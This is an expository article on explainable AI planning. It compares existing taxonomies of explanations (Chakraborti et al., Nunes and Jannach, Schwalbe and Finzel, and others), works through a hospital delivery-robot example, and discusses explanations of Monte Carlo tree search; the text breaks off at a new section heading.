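# Classifying explanations of plans and automated decisions: the existing taxonomies and why none yet covers the field

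## Planning, explanation and a worked example

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a computer can work out in advance a series of actions that will achieve a goal. Warehouse robots use it to choose their paths, and logistics firms use it to route goods. Explainable planning (XAIP) studies how a planning system can explain its plans to the people who work with them, approve them or have to repair them. People need these explanations because a plan can run to hundreds of steps, and the person reading it often has different information from the computer and little patience for working through the calculations.

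### The planning problem

A planning problem describes the states the world can be in, the actions that turn one state into another, a starting state and a goal. Every action has preconditions (what must be true before the action is possible), effects (what it changes) and a cost. Suppose a hospital robot has to take a parcel from the depot to a ward, and there are three routes: a corridor behind a locked door, a ramp and a lift. The robot has seven possible actions.

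| Action | Preconditions | Effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch door card | Robot at the depot | Robot has the card | 1 |
| Load parcel | Robot and parcel at the depot | Parcel on the robot | 1 |
| Take corridor | Robot at the depot, with the card | Robot at the ward | 6 |
| Take ramp | Robot at the depot | Robot at the ward | 8 |
| Take lift | Robot at the depot, lift in service | Robot at the ward | 3 |
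| Unload parcel | Robot at the ward, parcel on the robot | Parcel at the ward | 1 |
| Run laboratory errand | Errand still open | Errand complete | 5 |

At the start, the robot and the parcel are at the depot, the robot has no card, and the lift is out of service. The goal is to deliver the parcel to the ward. Costs are measured in units of battery charge, and the robot has 12 units in all. The staff would also like the robot to run the laboratory errand on the same charge, but this is optional.

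A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal, with each action's preconditions true when it is executed. The corridor plan (fetch the card, load, take the corridor, unload) costs 1 + 1 + 6 + 1 = 9. The ramp plan (load, take the ramp, unload) costs 10. A lift plan would cost 5 if the lift were running. The lowest-cost plan is not unique, since the robot can load the parcel before it fetches the card and the total is still 9.

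The planner is the algorithm that searches for a plan. The model is the planner's description of the world and its actions, which in the hospital example means the table and the facts about the starting state. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) quotes planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that models should contain "axioms, not advice". Nothing in the table recommends the corridor, and the same planner would work just as well with a table about a factory. Because the model is separate from the planner, a nurse with the table and a pencil can check that the corridor plan works and has a cost of 9 without knowing how the planner found it. To check that no other plan has a lower cost, the nurse also needs the alternatives, and a realistic problem has far too many to write down.

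Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020), in *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, put this compactly. Let $A$ be the set of actions and $S$ the set of states. A planning problem $\Pi$ then comes with a transition function

$$\delta_\Pi : A \times S \to S \times \mathbb{R},$$

which takes an action and a state and returns the next state and a cost. For "take ramp" and a state with the robot at the depot, it returns the state with the robot at the ward, and the number 8. (Preconditions stay implicit in this notation.) A planner $\mathbb{A}$ takes the problem together with a desired property $\tau$ and returns a solution:

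$$\mathbb{A} : \Pi \times \tau \mapsto \pi.$$

The property $\tau$ might be soundness, meaning that the plan reaches the goal, or optimality, meaning that no other plan has a lower cost. A planner that guarantees only soundness may correctly return either the ramp plan or the corridor plan. So a request to explain a plan is incomplete until someone specifies which property the plan should have.

*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2025) describes classical planning as planning in which the system has complete knowledge of its surroundings, nothing changes unless the system changes it, and each action has one certain result. The robot example has fitted this description so far. Now suppose that the card reader on the corridor door fails one time in ten and leaves the robot at the depot. A fixed sequence of actions no longer works after such a failure, because its next step is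 to unload a parcel that never left. A policy, which gives an action for every state, already covers the robot that is still at the depot with the card, the parcel and less charge. Researchers usually describe such problems as Markov decision processes, in which an action can lead to several states, each with its own probability. In reinforcement learning, the system learns a policy from experience. Planning and reinforcement learning both belong to sequential decision-making, which *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) defines as making related decisions over time, where earlier decisions can influence later ones.

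A classifier has the simpler task of taking one input, such as a photograph of the parcel, and returning one answer, such as the label "fragile". Someone who doubts the label can ask which part of the photograph mattered. Doubts about a plan usually involve more than one step, because the reason for a step often lies elsewhere in the plan. Fox and colleagues describe a planner for an electricity network that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon. It did this to keep supply within thermal limits during the evening peak, when the load would be too heavy for anyone to reconfigure the network. Someone looking only at the state of the network in the early afternoon could not have seen this reason.

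A planner can fail to produce a plan, whereas a classifier ordinarily returns some label for any input. People therefore ask why there is no plan, a question that hardly arises for classifiers. Baier and colleagues treat a single decision as a limiting case of sequential decisions, and a rather uninteresting one to explain, because several of the difficulties appear only when one decision follows another.

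### Questions, answers and audiences

People around the hospital robot might ask:

- Why fetch the card?
- Why not take the lift?
- Why not take the ramp?
- Why not do both errands, the delivery and the laboratory run?

Sorting the answers requires separating the thing explained, the content that explains it and the audience. With the card, the thing explained is a single action. With the ramp, it is a choice between whole plans, and with the laboratory, it is something the robot leaves undone. The content might be a line of the table, a rival plan with its cost, or a piece of the planner's search. The audience might be a nurse waiting for the parcel, the technician who updates the table, or the programmer who wrote the planner. Chakraborti and colleagues call them the end user, the domain designer and the algorithm designer.

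Different people can ask the same question for different reasons. A nurse who rode in the lift last week and asks "Why not the lift?" is probably just surprised. A technician who asks it may suspect an error in the table, and a programmer may want to know whether the search ever considered the lift.

These roles can also change with the question. A plan is usually the thing explained, but when a porter wonders why the robot is standing at the depot, the plan explains the robot's behaviour. Chakraborti and colleagues cite work of this kind, in which a plan accounts for a set of observations. They name the algorithm, the model and the plan as components that can contribute to an explanation, though they also write of explaining the algorithm's steps. Baier and colleagues give a similar list (the decision sequence, the algorithm and the environment), but theirs is explicitly a list of things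 to explain. Matching the two lists item by item may therefore mean comparing the content of an explanation with its subject.

Chakraborti and colleagues say that a successful explanation should leave the person able to verify that the plan has the property $\tau$, for instance by seeing that a rival plan fails or is no better. Yet in their account the questioning ends when the person is satisfied. This is a weaker test, because people could also be satisfied by false explanations, which a system produces in some of the research they cite.

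### From expert systems to explainable planning

The demand that a program justify its conclusions is about as old as the expert system, a program that gives advice from rules that specialists supplied. MYCIN, which a Stanford team built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, began with a debugging command, RULE, that displayed in the programming language LISP whichever rule had prompted the program's latest question. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN project, the team realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a physician. Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY, which a user could repeat to climb from the immediate purpose of a question to the topmost goal, and added HOW for going back down. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter that revises a paper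 of 1977, listed nine types of explanation that such a system should offer, among them why it did not use a piece of information and why it failed to make a decision. Translated rules had a limit, which Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, illustrated from the kitchen: one can bake a good cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder, and a program can likewise perform well without containing the reasons its programmer had. Physicians did want explanations. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, had 146 of them rate 15 possible demands on such systems from −2 to +2. The ability to explain advice came top, at 1.42, while never making an incorrect diagnosis scored −0.45. (More than half of the sample had signed up for a course on medical computing, so these were not typical physicians.)

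The current wave of research took its name and much of its direction from a programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, date its launch to May 2017 and describe 11 teams that developed machine-learning techniques, plus one that studied the psychology of explanation. Six of the 11 worked at least partly on decision policies for autonomous systems, so the programme covered more than classifiers, but its common focus was on systems that learn. Fox, Long and Magazzeni responded in 2017 with a proposal they called explainable planning, based on six questions that a planner should be able to answer. They argued that planners start with an advantage because they work from models that people can read and because their programmers can follow each choice. This advantage is limited, since a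 nurse may not understand what is clear to a programmer, and Fox and colleagues concede that even the results of linear programming, a well-established method, remain hard to explain. The International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS) held the first workshop on the subject in Delft in June 2018. Its announcement, ICAPS's *EXplainable AI Planning* (2018), included questions about how a system could explain that no solution is possible, or respond to a user who wants to know why the search is taking so long. It also included a remark by David Aha, the invited speaker, that DARPA's programme "could have been called XML rather than XAI". A second workshop followed in Berkeley in 2019, and the series reached its ninth edition in 2026 under the name Human-Aware and Explainable Planning, according to Vasileiou's *Call for Papers* (2026).

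### Rival ways of sorting the answers

Researchers have classified explanations for as long as they have built them, but by different criteria. MYCIN's designers classified them by the question being answered, as did Fox and colleagues, who used a different list of questions. Chakraborti and colleagues classify them by whether they draw on the algorithm, the model or the plan. They divide model-based explanations into inference reconciliation, which helps a person follow reasoning too long or hard to do alone, and model reconciliation, which corrects a person's mistaken beliefs about the problem. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues, 2020) divides explanations into three families. Attributive explanations answer "what" and "why" questions, contrastive explanations answer "why not" and "what if" questions, and actionable explanations tell a person how to get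 a better outcome.

These schemes group the hospital questions differently. Suppose a nurse asks all four and has one false belief, that the lift is running. The card question is the only attributive one by the test of Čyras and colleagues, and the lift, ramp and laboratory questions are all contrastive. The test of Chakraborti and colleagues instead separates the lift question from the other three, because it rests on a false belief. Neither grouping subdivides the other, so neither scheme can simply become a branch of the other. The second grouping also depends on what the nurse believes. If the nurse already knew that the lift was not running, "Why not take the lift?" would belong with the other three questions.

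The same difficulty recurs across the published schemes, so it is hard to say whether two systems that claim to explain plans do the same job. Baier and colleagues surveyed explanation in planning, reinforcement learning and robotics, and in 2026 they still listed a unified taxonomy among the critical next steps.

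## What a comprehensive taxonomy would have to do

The unified taxonomy that Baier and colleagues want would have to meet a standard that the existing schemes miss. Having more categories would not be enough, because those schemes already have plenty.

### Taxonomies, lists and facets

A taxonomy divides a class of things into subclasses by stated criteria, and may then divide the subclasses again. This is traditionally called logical division. Frické's *Logical division*, following a 1918 logic textbook, defines it as the resolution of a class into the subclasses that compose it. A list, such as the four questions about the hospital robot, is weaker because nothing in it shows whether an item is missing.

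Unlike a taxonomy, a survey's table of contents only has to assign each paper to a chapter. The survey's author can add a chapter because a topic is popular and end with one called "other approaches". Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, complain that some published taxonomies are no more than tables of contents of this kind.

A faceted classification places each item on several independent scales instead of on one branch of a tree. ISKO's *facet analysis*, an encyclopedia article on how libraries organise knowledge, quotes the classification theorist B. C. Vickery, who in 1960 described "homogeneous, mutually exclusive facets, each derived from single characteristic of division". The robot's explanations could have three facets: the thing explained, the content and the audience. Three terms in each facet, such as nurse, technician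 and programmer for the audience, would give 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. A tree with the same detail would need 27 end points, and its designer would have to decide whether to divide by audience first or last.

Information systems researchers use "taxonomy" for something very like a set of facets. *An Improved Method for Taxonomy Development* defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with characteristics that exclude one another and together cover every object. A scheme called a taxonomy may therefore be either a tree or a set of facets. In both cases, the categories must meet the same two conditions, at each level of a tree or within each facet.

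### Four tests

A taxonomy should divide by a single principle at each level. Suppose someone sorts the robot's explanations into explanations of single actions, explanations for nurses and explanations in words. The first group depends on what is explained, the second on the audience and the third on the format, so a sentence telling a nurse that the robot fetched the card to open the corridor door belongs in all three.

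The categories should not overlap. Classifying by a single principle helps prevent overlap but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a technician who asks about the ramp might learn that the ramp plan costs 10 and the corridor plan 9, because the table lists the ramp's cost as 8. If explanations are classified by content alone, this answer could fit two categories, since it contains both a rival plan and a line of the table.

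A comprehensive taxonomy should have a place for every known case, though nobody can list every possible one. The laboratory question is a good test. The errand and the delivery that uses the least charge together need 14 units, and the robot has 12. No plan does both, so a scheme that sorts explanations by the part of the plan they explain has no category for the answer.

Finally, the scheme should be useful. A single category called "explanation" covers everything without overlap and is worthless. In a useful scheme the category tells people something further, such as what information a system needs to produce the explanation, or which user studies are relevant to it. The scheme also has to work in other people's hands, so independent people who sort the same explanations should mostly sort them alike. The usual measure of this for two people is Cohen's kappa,

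$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which they agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each category. Say two people sort 100 explanations into contrastive and non-contrastive, and agree on 80. If each puts half in either group, chance would give 50 agreements and kappa is 0.6. If each calls 90 of them contrastive, chance would give 82, and kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than random sorting. Lopsided categories are a real possibility with plans, since three of the four hospital questions are contrastive.

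Taxonomy designers seldom check any of this. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013) offered a procedure to replace ad hoc construction in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*. *Taxonomy Research in Information Systems* reviewed 33 articles published in leading information systems journals between 2013 and 2018. Few followed any specific method, and hardly any evaluated the taxonomy they proposed. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021) published further guidance in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*.

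### Which tests can bend

A designer can give up the single principle of division when the scheme only has to help people browse, as in a website's menu, but the categories will then overlap, usually without warning. The principle may also be wrong for some subjects. *Logical Division* (2016), an article in the journal *Knowledge Organization*, concludes that logical division seems unsuitable for living organisms, because their classification has to take account of ancestry. It also finds that logical division works for artificial kinds, which presumably include the explanations that programs produce.

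Categories may also overlap, if the designer allows several labels per item and says so. The category counts can then sum to more than the number of items, and one label no longer rules out another. A taxonomy needs to cover only what its title claims. A taxonomy of explanations for film recommendations can therefore omit robots, but one that claims to be comprehensive can't use its scope to justify the omission.

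A taxonomy's usefulness depends on its purpose, so one that helps programmers may reasonably do little for nurses. Agreement among the people using it to sort explanations matters much more. If two careful people can't agree on where an explanation belongs, they also can't agree on whether the categories overlap or whether some explanations fit none of them. Some disagreement about borderline cases is tolerable.

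### Why "exclusive" categories overlap

The best evidence on how well published taxonomies work comes from explainable AI (XAI) in general, where most of the work concerns trained models such as classifiers. Speith (2022), in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021, chosen as representative rather than through a systematic search. Speith grouped the papers by how they build their categories, matched categories that seemed equivalent, and checked where the taxonomies put seven well-known methods.

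The taxonomies take four approaches. One paper sorts methods mainly by their functioning, meaning how they extract information from a model, for example by altering an input slightly and observing how the output changes. Another sorts mainly by result, such as a ranking of input features or a simpler stand-in for the model. Five papers take what Speith calls the conceptual approach and classify methods along several separate dimensions, such as whether a method explains one prediction or the whole model. The remaining four mix these approaches. Their upper levels are orderly, but at the bottom they place four categories side by side: explanation by simplification, explanation by feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation.

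LIME, one of the most widely known methods, fits all four of those categories, although a reader would naturally take them as alternatives. It removes parts of an input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model is a simplification, and its weights give the relevance of each feature. For a photograph, the result can appear as highlighted regions, and it covers only one prediction. The categories overlap because they describe different things: what the method builds, what it reports, how it displays the report, and how much it covers. This is the same failure of the single principle, here in the published literature. Among the four mixed papers, Speith found one with an explicit acknowledgement that methods can belong to several categories.

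Some of the disagreements come from loosely defined categories. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients both estimate how much each input feature mattered. McDermid and colleagues class DeepLIFT as perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients as gradient-based. Samek and Müller put Integrated Gradients under perturbation and DeepLIFT under methods that exploit the model's structure, a category that includes gradients. Both taxonomies are sorting these methods by how they function, yet they reach opposite answers. Belle and Papantonis list counterfactual explanations as local explanations in their overview but describe them under simplification in their text. Speith recommends separating the dimensions, along with a searchable database and a decision tree. Separating the dimensions would resolve the disagreement over LIME, but the one over DeepLIFT also needs tighter definitions. The comparison here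 covers seven well-known methods and relies on one reader, which is enough to show that such reversals happen but not to estimate how common they are.

### A taxonomy for systems that give advice

Nunes and Jannach (2017), in *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, built their taxonomy up from published studies. They searched four databases in August 2016, retrieved 1,209 papers and kept 217 studies of advice-giving systems, from 1980s medical expert systems to online recommenders. They labelled each explanation's content and on-screen presentation, merged labels that expressed the same idea, and combined the result with earlier taxonomies.

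The outcome is a faceted classification. Six facets describe an explanation as a whole:

- its objective, from the provider's commercial goals down to purposes such as transparency;
- its target, which is one alternative, a group of alternatives or the whole decision;
- its generality, meaning whether the method depends on a particular domain or algorithm;
- its responsiveness to the user's situation;
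- its level of detail;
- what triggers its display.

Further facets describe the content and presentation of each component on the screen, including any baseline for comparison.

Nunes and Jannach's taxonomy does fairly well at dividing by a single principle, because purposes, contents and formats each have their own facet. The facets are not wholly independent, as Nunes and Jannach point out, because a baseline makes no sense when the target is the whole decision. They also allowed several content labels per study, and applied 17 labels 258 times to 190 studies, so the labels' shares add up to about 136 per cent. One researcher analysed each paper and consulted a second on borderline cases. This was sensible for 1,209 papers, but it doesn't measure whether people working independently would classify them the same way.

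The taxonomy covers only systems that choose from a limited number of alternatives. It excludes those that compute a single mathematically optimal solution, as many planners do. "Why not take the ramp?" still fits if the ramp plan and the corridor plan are treated as alternatives, like two cameras in a shop. The taxonomy has no place for "Why fetch the card?", because fetching the card is a step inside an alternative and the smallest target is a whole alternative. Even if the step were treated as a feature of the corridor plan, as weight is a feature of a camera, the explanation would not fit, because the robot fetches the card for the sake of a later step and no facet records how one step depends on another.

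The review still included at least one study of sequential decisions. It concerned a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the system is also uncertain about the current state. Explanations translated from that process increased transparency and trust compared with no explanation. The taxonomy covers the purpose and format of those explanations but not the fact that the decisions formed a sequence.

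### A survey of surveys

Schwalbe and Finzel set out to unify the existing taxonomies. They analysed more than 70 surveys published up to early 2021, merged synonymous terms and applied the resulting taxonomy to more than 50 methods. They describe it as complete for the practically relevant aspects that the literature had considered. Its top level follows the steps of building an explanation system: defining the problem, designing the "explanator" (the component that produces explanations) and choosing metrics to evaluate it.

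The scheme follows a single principle, but that principle divides design decisions rather than kinds of explanation, which is why metrics appear in it. It is a checklist in the form of a tree, and each method receives an entry on many branches. This is a reasonable way to help an engineer specify a system. The lower levels apply the principle less consistently. The types of output include examples, contrastive examples, feature importance, rules and graphs, although a rule can be contrastive and a contrastive example is an example. LIME is hard to place in this scheme too, and Schwalbe and Finzel call it a corner case.

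The typical tasks they list are clustering, regression, classification, detection and segmentation (dividing an image into regions). They list the model's processing, inner representations, development during training, uncertainty and data as things a method can explain. Neither list includes plans or policies, even though two of the surveys they reviewed are on reinforcement learning. They do suggest extending questions about classification over time, to ask why the model chose a class in a given stretch of the input. This suits a video, where the input itself extends over time. For the robot, such a question would direct attention to the state of the depot when it fetched the card, but the reason it fetched the card is a locked door that it reaches later.

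The lift question shows a different gap. Schwalbe and Finzel leave the background of the person receiving the explanation to other work. Their scheme therefore can't separate questions based on a false belief from other questions, a distinction that Chakraborti and colleagues make.

A survey of surveys is likely to miss whatever those surveys leave out. The search terms Schwalbe and Finzel report combine words such as "explain", "taxonomy" and "deep learning", and none refers to planning. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Saeed and Omlin (2021) reviewed 58 papers on the field's challenges and listed explainable planning as a research direction, but only two of those papers had raised it. Schwalbe and Finzel concede that their survey is incomplete and will go out of date, and that subfields may prefer their own structure.

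### Coverage and agreement

Many taxonomies already exist. Speith knew of six papers from 2021 alone that presented some form of taxonomy, and Nunes and Jannach cite eleven taxonomies that preceded theirs. The statement that no comprehensive classification of explanations for plans exists combines two claims, neither of which is that taxonomies are scarce.

No published scheme has a place for every kind of explanation that planning researchers have already produced, including explanations of single steps, of missing plans and of mistaken beliefs. Researchers also haven't settled on a common scheme or even a common vocabulary. Saeed and Omlin report that researchers use different names for similar concepts and the same name for different ones. Neither Nunes and Jannach nor Schwalbe and Finzel tested whether independent people would apply their categories in the same way.

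Claims about a taxonomy's coverage and about agreement among its users need different evidence. One published explanation that fits none of the categories is enough to show that coverage is incomplete. Measuring agreement requires having several people classify the same explanations with the same definitions and comparing the results.

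## Classification by what is explained and to whom

Baier and colleagues still refer readers to the 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues for an introduction to explainable planning. The survey classifies explanations on two scales, the part of the planning system they draw on and the person who receives them. Each scale is useful by itself, but most of the problems come from the table that combines them.

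### Algorithm, model and plan

An algorithm-based explanation describes what the planner did while it searched. The clearest example in the survey is a tool that draws the search tree, a branching record of the states the planner considered. For the hospital robot, the drawing might show that the planner tried each route in turn and immediately rejected the one that used the lift.

A model-based explanation relies only on the description of the problem. "The robot fetched the card because it can't use the corridor without one" is model-based, and it stays true whichever planner produced the plan. Most of the research in the survey is about explanations of this kind.

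A plan-based explanation presents the plan or policy itself, usually in a shorter form. Some programs describe a robot's route at different levels of detail. Others leave out unimportant features of the state or break a long policy into subgoals.

Chakraborti and colleagues define success in the same way for all of these. Someone asks why the planner chose the plan $\pi$ and not a rival plan $\pi'$, which they call the foil. The explanation $\mathcal{E}$ succeeds if it enables the person to derive $\pi$ from the problem $\Pi$ and the desired property $\tau$, and to verify that either

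$$\mathbb{A}:\Pi\times\tau\not\mapsto\pi' \quad\text{or}\quad \mathbb{A}:\Pi\times\tau\mapsto\pi' \text{ but } \pi\equiv\pi' \text{ or } \pi>\pi'.$$

The arrow is best read as "may correctly return", because otherwise the first condition would hold for every plan except the one the planner chose. The foil must either lack the desired property or be no better than the chosen plan. Suppose the robot follows the corridor plan and the property is soundness. A foil that uses the lift is unsound because the lift is out of service. A foil that loads the parcel before fetching the card works, but it costs the same 9 units, so the two plans are equivalent. The ramp plan also works, but it costs 10, so the corridor plan is better.

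A foil need not be a complete plan. In "Why doesn't the robot use the lift?", the foil is every plan in which the robot uses the lift, and in "Why this plan?", it is every other plan.

### Who should get which explanation

Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish three audiences, which in the hospital are the nurse, the technician and the programmer. They classify explanations by both audience and kind as follows, with the model-based kind split into its two forms.

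| Audience | Algorithm-based | Model-based, aiding reasoning | Model-based, correcting beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Domain designer | No | Yes | Not applicable |
| Algorithm designer | Yes | No | No |

Plan-based explanations have no column, although the survey has a section on them. The person who wrote a model can be wrong about it, and the survey itself describes a system that uses belief correction to help domain designers whose model turns out to have no solution. "Not applicable" presumably reflects the assumption that the writer can't be wrong.

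The table rules out algorithm-based explanations for end users, but the true answer to an end user's question can be algorithm-based. Suppose the planner tries short plans before long ones and stops at the first that works. It returns the ramp plan, which has three actions and a cost of 10, before reaching the corridor plan, which has four actions and a cost of 9. When a nurse waiting for a parcel asks why the robot didn't take the corridor, no fact in the model supplies the reason, since the corridor was available and had the lower cost. The planner missed it because of its search order and stopping rule. The nurse doesn't want to read a search tree, but can understand that the planner takes the first route that works.

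The formal definition doesn't work here either. The corridor plan is sound and has a lower plan cost, so neither condition holds and no explanation could succeed. One could compare the plans by soundness alone and call them equivalent, but then the nurse learns only that both routes reach the ward. The definition works only when the planner's choice is at least as good as the foil, which many practical planners don't guarantee. The same problem arises in robot motion planning, which Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) classified separately and where the answer may have to mention the algorithm's parameters. In their 2026 overview, which shares an author with the survey, Baier and colleagues are less strict about audiences and intend explanations of the algorithm for "more technical end-users".

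Proofs that a problem has no solution are a more direct contradiction. Such a proof can take the form of a certificate, which describes a set of states that includes every state the system can reach and none that meets the goal. For the robot with 12 units of charge, the set would contain no state in which both the delivery and the laboratory errand are complete. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss this model-based content under explanations that aid reasoning, and write that it gives algorithm designers useful debugging information. A programmer whose planner reports "no plan exists" needs to know whether the report is correct or caused by a bug. In the table, however, algorithm designers have a "no" for every model-based explanation.

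A single person can also hold two of the roles. If the hospital's technician wrote both the planner and the table of actions, the scheme both recommends and rules out the same explanation for that person. According to the survey, the two designers are different people in most real applications and may have no expertise in common. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception, a system for assigning passengers to vehicles in which either the user or the algorithm engineer sets the constraints, so nobody is purely a domain designer. The rows make more sense as roles that a person takes on for one question. But then the audience can't be identified without the question, so the audience scale is no longer independent of what the person wants to know.

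The content categories also overlap. The survey lists four published works under algorithm-based explanation, and all but one, a tool that draws search trees, also appear under another heading. One of those three condenses a neural network's policy into a small finite-state machine, which can fairly be described as both a look inside the algorithm and a summary of the policy.

### What the survey leaves out

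The survey by Chakraborti and colleagues covers explanations of a plan as the solution to a given planning problem. Its stated exclusions include goal reasoning, in which a system changes its own goals. *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Langley and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a military robot that abandons a high-priority goal for another, and a commander who wants to know why. The hospital robot might likewise put down its parcel to run the laboratory errand. The survey's notation can't express a question about this change, because $\pi$ and $\pi'$ always solve the same problem with the same goal.

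The survey also excludes plans that fail because the world contains something the model lacks, such as a wet floor on the ramp. Every precondition of "take ramp" holds, so a model-based explanation would show that the plan works even though the robot is stuck at the bottom. The survey omits what happens during execution as well. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, argues that a system whose plan goes wrong can still explain why it changed course and how the new plan responds to the surprise. In 2026 Baier and colleagues still listed unmodelled events and changes of plan among the open questions.

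The survey also excludes behaviour that a designer chose so that nobody would need an explanation. If staff expect to see the robot on the ramp, it could take the ramp at a cost of 10 and raise no questions. Researchers call such a plan explicable. They also describe behaviour as legible, predictable or transparent, and Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) found in *Explicability?* that these terms overlapped in meaning and sometimes conflicted. Anyone extending a taxonomy to cover this work would first have to settle what the terms mean.

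These omissions are fair in a survey limited to six pages, but a comprehensive taxonomy would need to cover everything left out. An and colleagues, who note that the field has no such taxonomy, roughly divide it into explanations given after a decision and planners that have explainability as one of their objectives. The 2020 categories were built for the first group.

### Local and global explanations

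Chakraborti and colleagues also distinguish local explanations, which concern a particular decision or plan, from global explanations, which concern the model in general. A local explanation would answer "Why did the robot fetch the card this morning?", while a global one would answer "What can the robot do on one charge?"

The distinction between local and global explanations is common throughout explainable AI, but researchers on sequential decisions draw it in different places. The 2020 survey lists summaries of whole policies as local. Reinforcement learning researchers class policies as global, according to *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, the report by Baier, Keane and colleagues on a September 2024 seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany. Both choices are defensible, because a policy is one solution to one problem for a planning researcher but more or less the whole system in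 reinforcement learning.

The reinforcement learning group at the seminar proposed classifying explanations on two axes instead of one, by how many states they cover and how much time. An explanation of why the robot takes the ramp now is local on both. "Whenever the lift is out of service, the robot fetches the card first" covers many states but only a single moment in each. An explanation of how fetching the card helps the robot four steps later starts from one state and covers a longer period. The axes aren't fully independent, since a longer period usually includes more states, but they allow a distinction that the terms "local" and "global" alone do not.

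### Explaining a search that relies on random simulation

The line between algorithm and plan is hardest to draw for Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which chooses actions by simulating many possible futures. Qian, Zhao and Miller (2026), in *M2-PALE*, describe four steps that the program repeats. It moves down its tree of known states to a promising one, adds a new state below it, plays at random from there to an end point, and updates the visit counts and rewards of the states it passed through. When its time is up, it typically takes the action with the most visits. On the way down, a standard rule is to pick the action $a$ with the highest value of

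$$\bar r_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the action's average reward so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $N$ is the number of visits to the current state, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is large for neglected actions, so the search does return to them now and then, but it spends most of its effort on those that look good.

Suppose the robot plans this way, and 820 of its 1,000 simulations begin by fetching the card. That count describes the search, and a nurse couldn't work it out from the table of actions, but it is also the reason the robot fetched the card. An explanation of the plan therefore has to refer to the algorithm if it is to include how the program decided.

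Chance complicates this further. The seminar report by Baier and colleagues separates environmental uncertainty, such as a card reader that sometimes fails, from algorithmic uncertainty, which comes from the random simulations. With the same inputs and a different random seed, the program may recommend a different action. When two routes are nearly equal, the answer to "Why this one?" may be that the random simulations happened to favor it.

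*Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that gives both kinds of explanation and can be applied to more than 1,400 games. In the board game Breakthrough, it explained a move by pointing to a proven win in two turns. Anyone who knows the rules can check that, so the explanation is effectively model-based. In Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, it chose a move with an estimated 54.91 per cent chance of winning, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, one of them 100 per cent. It explained that the rival moves had slightly lower scores on a second measure, which credits a move for simulations in which it came later as well as those in which it came first. The rules of Gomoku do not account for that choice, which depends on which optional enhancements the programmer had switched on.

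Passenger transport is a less tidy domain than board games. The system of An and colleagues answers dispatchers' questions by turning them into formulas in computation tree logic, a language for statements about branching futures. For instance,

$$AG\,(t_{\text{est}} \le t_d + t_a)$$

states that in every future state the estimated time is no later than the requested drop-off time plus an allowance. The program checks the formula against the search tree and fills in a template. In one example, it reports about 150 simulated futures, a late arrival in about 10 per cent of cases and an average delay of 23 minutes. This reads like a forecast. But the program computes the percentage from the states in its search tree, and MCTS examines promising futures more than others, so a dispatcher shouldn't take it as the plain probability of a late arrival.

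Questions about a vehicle that the planner rejected early are harder to answer, because the search tree may contain almost nothing about it. In that case, the program runs more search from the point of rejection. The explanation comes from this additional search rather than from the plan or the search that produced it, and the 2020 scheme has no obvious place for it.

Later systems rely more on language models. *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (An, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates questions about a particular decision, for which it defines 26 types, from questions about how MCTS works in general, which a language model answers with passages from a small knowledge base. The answers are in effect local and global explanations of the algorithm. On 620 prepared questions, the framework raised Llama 3.1's score on an automatic test of factual consistency from 26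 to 68 per cent.

Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, drop the logic formulas and have a language model explain the recorded tree directly, so experts don't have to rewrite templates whenever the problem changes. They tested it on 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery frozen lake, but ran no user study. Of the 21 answers, 15 mentioned all the evidence they were checked for, which is a low bar. The sample answer in the paper gives the risk of moving down as 34.1 per cent in one paragraph and 78.4 per cent in the next. If the first figure were right, moving down would be safer than the move the agent chose.

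Qian and colleagues explain how a program tends to play over many games. They recorded 100 games of simplified checkers for each side, extracted recurring patterns with methods that businesses use to map their workflows, and had a language model describe the patterns. These patterns are neither plans, since no single game has to follow them, nor steps of the algorithm.

### Structural, preference and process explanations

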